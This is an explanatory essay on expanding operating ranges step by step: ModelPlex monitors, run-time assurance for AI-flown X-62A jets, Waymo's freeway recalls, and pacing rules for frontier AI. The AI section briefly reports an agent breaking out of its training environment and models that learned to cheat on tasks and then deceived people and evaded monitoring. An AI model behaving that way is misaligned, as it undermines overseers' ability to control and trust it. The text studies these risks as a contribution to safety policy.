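Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write in *ModelPlex* that "all bets are off" once the world stops behaving like the model behind a proof. Their ModelPlex method uses the verified model to generate a monitor that checks for this mismatch during operation, along with a proof that the monitor checks the right conditions.

The running example is a water tank. Suppose it holds 10 litres and a controller adjusts the flow at least once a second. In the model, the amount of water changes at exactly the rate the controller chooses. The controller may add water no faster than would fill the remaining space in one second, so with 9.5 litres in the tank the limit is 0.5 litres a second. A computer can prove that the tank never overflows under these rules.

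If the controller commands 0.8 litres a second at that level, the monitor rejects the command and starts a fallback action, such as draining the tank, so the controller itself doesn't need a proof. The monitor also checks whether the tank then behaves as the model predicts. Suppose the tank holds 5 litres, the controller adds 0.4, and a second later the sensor reads 5.5. A simple alarm for a nearly full tank would not go off, but the ModelPlex monitor would, because the reading is 0.1 litres more than the model allows. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts this check of the whole model with Simplex, an older design in which a monitor checks only the controller's decisions.

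Engineers can guarantee that the fallback works only if they limit how wrong the model can be. If a leak adds at most 0.1 litres a second and the monitor checks once a second, 0.1 litres of spare space is enough to hold what leaks in between checks. No reserve is enough if the leak could be any size. Sensor readings are also inexact, and a monitor that required them to match the model exactly would reject almost all of them. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to uncertain sensors.

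ModelPlex doesn't widen the proved range, but it can detect when a system has left it, which makes it harder to extend the range without anyone noticing. But some assumptions are difficult to monitor. The small delivery vehicle's proof assumed a friction coefficient of at least 0.7. While the vehicle drives at a steady speed, it may move the same way on ice as on a dry road. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared would show that the coefficient is at least 0.2, but confirming 0.7 requires braking at nearly 7. As in a flutter test, a weak disturbance can fail to reveal a dangerous condition.

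### Learning from flights without fixed test points

*Physics-informed Gaussian Processes for Safe Envelope Expansion* (Harp, Ott and colleagues, 2025) applies Gaussian processes to flight testing itself. Harp and colleagues aim to learn from whatever conditions the pilot actually flew, because flying exact test points can take many attempts. In one large US Air Force programme with 2,199 test points, pilots flew 13,500 manoeuvres, an average of about six per point, to get usable data within the tolerances.

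Researchers used data from the T-38C training jet to estimate its pitching moment, the tendency of the air to turn the nose up or down. The inputs were eight measurements, including Mach number, angle of attack and the position of the tail surface. They deliberately started with a model of a different aircraft, the larger A-7E, and used a Gaussian process to learn the difference between that model and the T-38C data. They then used the result to calculate the frequency and damping of the short period, a quick nodding motion that follows a disturbance in pitch.

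At Mach 0.7 and 32,000 feet, the calculated frequency was 0.317 hertz, compared with 0.380 in an earlier flight-test study. A simple linear model gave 0.250. The damping ratio was 0.329 against 0.290 in the earlier study. The new method therefore predicted a slower nodding motion that dies away in fewer cycles. Harp and colleagues also compared their predictions with older T-38 data at several speeds. The table gives the typical error of the predictions beside the typical variation within the older data:

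| Mach number | Frequency error (Hz) | Variation in older data (Hz) | Damping error | Variation in older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5) | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| Moderate (0.7) | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| High (0.9) | 0.107 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.021 |

At low speed, the predictions differed from the older tests about as much as those tests differed from each other. At high speed, the frequency error was 13 times the variation in the older data. Harp and colleagues point out that the older data are sparse, which makes the variation look smaller than it is. But the frequency error itself grew ninefold from low to high speed, and a team expanding an envelope needs the most accuracy at high speed.

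The data came from a slow "roller coaster" manoeuvre instead of the sharp inputs that engineers normally use to excite the short period. Harp and colleagues put its frequency at 0.0036 hertz, about 1 percent of the short-period frequency. They appear to have divided the rate of change of the angle of attack, 1.3 degrees a second, by 360, which does not give the frequency of an oscillation. If the angle rose and fell by 5 degrees at that rate, a cycle would take about 8 seconds, and the frequency would be about a third of the short period's. The manoeuvre was still gentler than a standard test. The method worked because the equations for the short period are well known, and it would not reveal a vibration missing from those equations, such as the scissors mode that destroyed the Bell 525.

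Harp and colleagues estimate from the number of repeated manoeuvres that their approach could shorten a test campaign at least sixfold, but they have not run a campaign to measure this. The method estimates the aircraft's behaviour. Despite the word "safe" in the paper's title, it has no safety threshold or safe set and doesn't limit where the crew may fly next, so a test team would have to add the rules for expansion.

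Harp, Ott and colleagues complain in a second paper, *A Data-Based Architecture for Flight Test without Test Points* (2025), that the Air Force was still expanding envelopes in 2024 with the experimental methods of 1964. *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) goes further and uses the model's uncertainty to choose the next manoeuvre during the flight. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible sequences of manoeuvres and concentrates on the promising ones. Choosing manoeuvres this way could reduce the number of flights that only confirm what engineers already know. But the model is often most uncertain about conditions far from any that the crew has flown, so a team also needs a rule like SafeOpt's that restricts the choice to conditions it can show to be safe.

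*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) predicts whether a manoeuvre already under way will become unsafe. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the allowance for error from a predictor's past errors. Given the errors from 99 earlier manoeuvres, the next error has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest. This method needs no cap on the slope and no norm, but the next manoeuvre has to come from the same statistical population as the earlier ones. The first manoeuvre beyond the cleared envelope usually doesn't, so the 95 percent figure may not apply when the crew most needs the warning.

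## Aircraft and cars driven by AI, opened up in steps

Algorithms such as SafeOpt need an upper limit on how fast a system's safety can change, and nobody can supply one for a neural network that flies a fighter or drives a taxi. The US Air Force and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have still widened the range of such systems. The Air Force let machine-learned controllers fly a jet, the X-62A, through increasingly demanding manoeuvres, with a trusted monitor ready to disconnect them. The jet went from its first AI flights to a dogfight against a human pilot in under a year. Waymo took its driverless cars from city streets onto freeways, but suspended its freeway rides twice in 2026.

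### A monitor around an unproven pilot

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. A system from the late 1990s protects it from bad experimental controllers by monitoring more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches any of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot in the cockpit. In 2022 the Air Force upgraded the computers so that they could run learned controllers, but it did not change the safety trips.

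Run-time assurance pairs the main controller with a monitor and a fallback. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats the main controller as a black box, which could be a neural network or a person. The monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works internally, so engineers can concentrate on proving or testing the monitor and the fallback. The paper calls this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until someone can prove enough about the networks themselves.

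Like any stop criterion, a trip has to be set below the real limit. Suppose the structure can carry 9 g, a controller can raise the load by 5 g a second, and the system needs 0.2 seconds to disconnect the controller and start reducing the load. The trip then has to fire at 8 g. Bill Gray, the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and a safety pilot on the AI flights, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

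A safety trip that activates too early interrupts useful flying, as the stick shaker did on the G650. The designers of Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s up before they hit the ground, made it wait until after a human pilot would have acted. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since 2014. Auto GCAS has no learned parts, so its record is evidence for monitors and fallbacks in general but doesn't show how well a neural network flies.

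Gray called the learned controllers "completely unproven", but the school rated all their test flights as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. The risk was low because the trips kept the aircraft inside the envelope that earlier crews had established. Within that envelope, the team was widening only the range of the controllers.

### From simulated opponents to a dogfight

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the flights with the Air Force under the Air Combat Evolution programme. In the first series, in late 2022, the controllers fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons from various starting positions. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems and some expected differences from the simulations.

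Crewed F-16s later replaced the simulated opponents. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team flew defensive manoeuvres first, then attacks and nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot very little time to take over. That is a good reason to leave such passes until last. The series ended in September 2023 with a dogfight between the AI and a human pilot.

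No count of the safety trips on these flights appears to be public. A total would be hard to interpret, because frequent trips could mean that a controller flew dangerously or that one limit was too tight, while a controller might have none because it flew well or because it never flew near a limit. To learn from the trips, engineers need to know which limit each one involved, what the aircraft was doing, and which version of the software was flying.

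### New software between flights

The version matters because the software kept changing. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Some of those lines may have had little to do with the learned controllers, and retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in ways that a list of edited lines would not show. In a conventional program, an engineer can often trace what a change affects and retest only that. But training adjusts numbers throughout the network, so training it to attack better may also alter how it defends.

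A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. If a controller completes n independent flights without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or about 3/n when n is large. For 21 flights by one version, p is 13 percent. If every flight used a new version and nothing carried over, each version would have a record of one flight, and p would be 95 percent.

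In practice, some evidence carries over to a new controller. The aircraft responds to its controls in the same way whichever program moves them, so measurements of that response stay valid. Engineers can still use the differences between simulation and flight to judge how far to trust the simulator when they try the next version in it. The record of the trips mostly stays valid too, since a trip doesn't depend on why the aircraft approached a limit. That record is weaker evidence if the new controller approaches limits faster than its predecessors did, or approaches several at once.

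Evidence about the controller's own behavior carries over least from one version to the next. If a version defended well last week, the team has a reason to expect the same from its successor but still has to check. It can do this with fairly little extra testing by repeating a few familiar test points before any new ones, as NASA planned to do with the X-59 after maintenance. The X-62A's controller could change rapidly because the aircraft's safety didn't depend mainly on it.

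### The X-62A since the dogfight

Disconnecting the controller ends the test, so researchers have also worked on a gentler kind of monitor. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tried one in simulation, on a model of the X-62A with a neural network at the controls. A control barrier function measures how far the system is from a limit. If h is that distance, the monitor requires

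dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the aircraft gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. With α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above its altitude floor may descend at 100 feet a second, but at 100 feet above the floor it may descend at only 10. A real aircraft can't change its descent instantly, so the monitor also has to allow for how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre.

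*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of such a monitor on the X-62A in September 2024. The monitor smoothly blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of cutting the pilot off. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A test pilot trying to break the system is a demanding test, but a trained network might produce a combination of commands that no pilot would think of.

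By December 2025 the X-62A was undergoing a large upgrade (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*). After three months of ground testing, the Air Force fitted in two short test programmes in April 2026. In one, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Live sensor data introduce a new kind of error. A controller can fly perfectly towards a target that the sensor has mislocated, and a limit on g or airspeed would not reveal the mistake.

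In the other programme, the team installed an autonomous agent from an outside developer and tested stronger rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits the user sets. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says the next phase will bring a new radar and more computing power.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had added a kit that automates the flight controls without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA did not mention an automatic equivalent of the X-62A's trips. If the F-16's pilots have to notice a problem and use the switch themselves, the X-62A's record is less reassuring, because that aircraft's monitor acted before the pilots did.

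### Waymo's route to the freeway

Waymo opened freeways to one group of riders at a time. In January 2024, Waymo (2024) announced that employees would begin taking driverless freeway trips around Phoenix, before any public riders. The company said it had prepared through structured tests, simulation and driving on public roads, and had drawn on years of experience with cars and trucks on freeways. Government Technology reports that Waymo staged rare hazards at a closed site, including an overturned car and a motorcyclist riding between lanes. Engineers then replayed such events many times in simulation with altered details.

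Waymo opened freeway trips to selected paying riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Employees and their guests had already been taking such trips for more than a year, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Waymo's *Taking riders further safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles as the basis for this step. The company later added Miami and Austin, bringing freeway driving to five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

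California also has to approve the operational design domain, the state's formal version of an operating range. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) concerns an extension of this domain to places including San Diego and Sacramento. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the larger domain on 21 November 2025. Waymo then had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which approved the plan on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval.

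But the state's minimum for testing is low. Under rules approved in April 2026, makers of light vehicles must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply for deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Waymo's comparison implies that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average human driver would have a roughly one in five chance of an injury crash in 50,000 miles, so finishing either phase without one proves very little about safety. Waymo drove far more than the state minimum on freeways before it offered freeway rides to the public.

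Starting with employees limited the number of trips and let Waymo hear about problems early, but it didn't make a closed lane any easier for the car to recognise. Waymo's stages, like the V-22 team's bands of weight and altitude, didn't follow the variable that mattered most. A build-up in driving conditions might have started with freeways that had no planned roadworks, then added marked closures with a specialist at the wheel, and left improvised police roadblocks until much later. Waymo may have done some of this in private testing, but its public stages expanded who could ride and where.

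### Into the closed lanes

The first known trouble came in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks on a freeway. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, an internal safety committee began reviewing all six events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned about closures and responded to them.

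Despite these measures, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). The committee restricted freeway trips again the next day. According to NHTSA's recall report, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

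Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help. It began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the later recall documents list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

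On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo said that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Rivers reports that at the end of November the company still had no fix for the closed-lane problem, and that the recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars.

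The committee had reacted within a day in April and May, so Waymo was able to stop freeway trips quickly. The recall report doesn't give the criteria the committee used. If Waymo had suspended freeway trips after any entry into an active closure until engineers could explain it, the trips would have stopped on 11 April, before the five entries on 19 April, and again in the autumn after the first of the eight incidents. These suspensions would have been expensive, and some might have been unnecessary. But by October Waymo had already tried to fix this failure twice, and each recurrence was evidence against its latest explanation.

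Waymo did narrow its range promptly after a different fault. On faster roads, its cars could slow down but fail to stop when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, and NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. An operating range can therefore shrink quickly when the dangerous condition, like heavy rain, is easy to name and forecast. Lane closures are harder to forecast because, although Waymo can look up planned roadworks, a police officer may close a lane without warning.

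### What an 82 percent reduction leaves out

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on average. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

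An average like this mostly reflects the conditions in which the cars drive most. Suppose 2 percent of the 271 million miles were on freeways, and the cars had injury crashes there at the full human rate of 3.8 per million miles. If the other 98 percent kept the fleet's average of about 0.7, there would be about 201 injury crashes in total, and the overall reduction would be 80 percent instead of 82, even though the cars had no advantage on freeways. Averages can also hide differences between cities. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin in its headline.

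A count of injury crashes also leaves out most of what went wrong. The eleven incidents in October and November added nothing to the total because nobody was hurt. The count does not distinguish a car that drives through an empty part of a work zone from one that narrowly misses a worker.

Even a long freeway record contains few examples of a rare event. Suppose a car meets an active lane closure once in 10,000 freeway miles. A million miles would then include about 100 closures. If the cars handled all of them correctly, the formula used for the X-62A's flights would still allow a failure rate as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, a fleet driving a million freeway miles a week would enter about three closed lanes a week.

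That calculation assumes that failures are independent, but Waymo's were not. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day, and five did so in Phoenix on another. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake at the same set of cones until somebody intervenes, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. A hundred passes through one well-marked closure therefore provide much less evidence than single passes through a hundred different closures.

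The miles also come from more than one version of the software. Waymo announced the 82 percent figure in September 2026, according to Slashdot, about three months after it began changing how its cars rank freeway hazards, so most of the miles probably came before the change. As with the X-62A, earlier evidence still has some value after an update, but it's weakest for the behaviour the engineers have just changed.

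A fix for one situation may also fail to cover a similar one. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On the same day as the second closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another recall because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A person would handle both situations the same way, by waiting for the signal to go.

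It's unclear from this whether barring the cars made California's roads safer. Human drivers also enter work zones, and the DMV's published reasons don't include a comparison of how often human drivers and Waymo's cars do so per mile. If human drivers do so more often, some passengers may have switched to a more dangerous form of transport. The DMV still had good reason to act, because Waymo's cars had kept entering work zones after two rounds of repairs and a single fault could affect every car in the fleet.

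### What each could fall back on

To detect that the X-62A had reached a limit, the monitor needed only to compare measurements such as load with fixed numbers, without interpreting the dogfight. Waymo's software had to recognise a construction zone before it could respond to one, and in some cases it didn't recognise the zone. A monitor that relies on the same perception as the controller may miss the same hazard. ModelPlex has a related weakness, since its monitor can check only the assumptions that the sensors can test.

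The X-62A also had a safe fallback. The trip steadied the aircraft, usually with plenty of sky around it, and gave control to a pilot who was already on board and paying attention. A driverless car can slow down, stop or ask for remote help. On a city street, stopping is often good enough. At 25 miles an hour, a car that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared stops in about 21 metres. At 65 miles an hour it needs about 140 metres, and it may end up stationary in front of fast traffic. Waymo extended its cars to roads where stopping, their simplest fallback, was much less safe. The software had to compare the risks of stopping or changing lanes with other hazards, and one of the two faults lay in that comparison.

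Waymo did have a good fallback for the fleet as a whole, because it could return all its cars to city streets, where it had far more experience. That fallback protected people only after somebody had noticed the pattern and decided to use it, whereas the X-62A's trips acted during the manoeuvre. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Those cars again have a human on board who can take over, as the X-62A always did, but the specialist may have to spot a closed lane without help from a monitor.

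## Capability steps and pauses for general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models such as Claude and GPT have no proved operating range to extend, because people use them for anything from tax questions to laboratory work and nobody has written a world model that covers all of it. A company can still use some parts of envelope expansion, but only some. It can limit the size of its steps, measure after each one, and stop when the results meet a criterion that it wrote down beforehand. However, a flight-test crew takes the same aircraft to a new speed, while an AI company's next step is often to train a new, more capable model.

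Limiting the size of a step requires a scale to measure it on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, at first measured steps by the computing power used in training. By late 2026 it was arguing with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, about which scale to use.

### From compute to the calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the precautions that laboratories take with dangerous microbes. Each level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic promised to pause if it became able to build stronger models before it had the safeguards for them. It also promised to define the tests for each new level before training models at the level below, and admitted that this involved "building the airplane while flying it".

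Anthropic's policy required tests for warning signs after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months regardless of any increase. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method halves the calculation needed for a given result, the same amount of calculation counts as twice as much effective compute. Anthropic aimed to set the warning signs at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the danger threshold.

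The buffer had to be larger than the step between tests. Suppose danger begins at 600 units of effective compute and the buffer is sixfold, so warning signs appear at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and the next test, after a fourfold increase, comes at 396. Training compute can still grow by about half before it reaches 600. With a threefold buffer, the warning signs would appear at 200, a model could pass at 199, and the next test would come at 796, well past the threshold. Anthropic's rule depended on abilities growing predictably with compute, just as SafeOpt depends on a cap on how fast safety can change.

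Later versions loosened the rule:

| Version | When Anthropic had to test or report | What it promised if safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | To pause scaling or delay deployment |
| October 2024 | Full tests after a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements made after training | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm |
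| February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months | No unconditional promise to pause |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise from the 2024 version. In the 2026 version, the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It kept some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

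Fixed time intervals are a poor way to space tests when progress is speeding up. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. If the doubling time halved, it would grow tenfold in six months. Anthropic can test more often than its timetable requires, but a rule based on effective compute would have required it to do so.

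### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic's reason was that its rivals might not pause too, in which case the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A flight-test team doesn't have this problem, because a grounded aircraft is no danger to anyone, whatever other manufacturers are doing.

The argument is strongest when competitors are close behind, as they are now. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. By withdrawing the promise early, it also gave up the main benefit of setting a stop criterion in advance. The company can still pause, but it now has to make that decision when it has the most to lose by pausing.

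One threshold in the 2026 policy is for models that could speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast is good practice, and the X-56A team also did so when it retuned its controller because the predicted margins at the next speed were too small. Under the policy, however, meeting the threshold leads to stronger security, monitoring and outside review, but not to an automatic stop.

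### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proposals. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

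This is a build-up approach with a condition attached to each step, but those conditions are still undefined. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They did say that OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models for a time in September, when an AI agent broke out of the closed environment in which it was training.

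Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for a slower pace in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that risk prevention needed time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people directing the work.

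Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the files that contain the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

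The 14-day wait is like landing to read the data before flying the next test point. It matters more for AI than for flight testing, because the new model may help to build the next one, and an unnoticed fault could affect both. The wait also causes little delay. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9 percent in two weeks. But the wait protects people only if somebody uses it to examine the model and has the authority to extend it.

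### Perplexity as a scale

Eight days before the two announcements, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a scale for such limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its loss is

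L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a 40 percent chance has a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5, as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Loss has advantages as a scale. It has kept falling as models improved, while benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to Pachocki's.

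Defining steps by loss also makes pauses more frequent when progress speeds up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to figures that Pachocki released for 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A company that had to stop for tests after every drop of 0.02 would have stopped about every 11 months at the old rate and every seven weeks at the new one.

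*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki named. The first is that companies' figures are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2. Companies could correct for this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also need to use the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which other companies can't see. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts.

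The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. It is above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable. If the floor were 0.70, a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove half of the remaining error, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only a tenth. The same reduction in loss may therefore correspond to very different gains in ability.

Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity is detached from evaluations that people can act on. A structural engineer knows roughly how much harder the air will push on a wing at the next test point, but nobody can say in advance what a drop of 0.02 in loss will enable a model to do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Without such predictions to compare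 with its test results, a company can't do the equivalent of model correlation.

### What the loss leaves out

The fourth difficulty, and the most serious, is that perplexity ignores everything that happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan compared loss with an index of overall capability. The Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports these figures from the comparison:

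| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, scores for Anthropic's models rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The V-22 team overloaded a rotor because its plan also failed to track the variable that mattered.

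Laws can have the same weakness. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

A limit on loss could make matters worse. Kaplan argues that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. For example, a model can learn to earn rewards by exploiting scoring mistakes. 极客慢生活 cites research Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

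Companies could also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and the logarithm of zero makes its loss infinite, so by this measure it would be the weakest model in the world. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. Some cases would be unclear, such as a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once for good technical reasons.

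Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard. The limit doesn't cover later training, which they see as a reason to add other limits. This seems right, since a flight envelope has several axes too, and no one expects an airspeed limit to prevent overloading. But a company that stayed within the perplexity limit could present itself as safe while its models became much more capable, so the additional limits are needed soon.

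### Other scales, and why they are getting harder to use

One alternative is to combine many benchmarks into a single score, as the research group Epoch AI does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, around the time companies began to concentrate on reinforcement learning. Tracking loss alone would have shown little of this at OpenAI. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

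Companies could also measure the process that produces the models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures relate more directly to the worry about self-improvement, but they describe one company's working methods, so they would be hard to turn into a limit that applies to every company.

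Testing ability directly is getting harder as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. To calibrate a set of such tasks, researchers need skilled people to do them. Three people each trying 50 tasks of 27 hours would need about 4,050 hours in total, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. At the current rate of progress, models could do tasks twice as long within four months.

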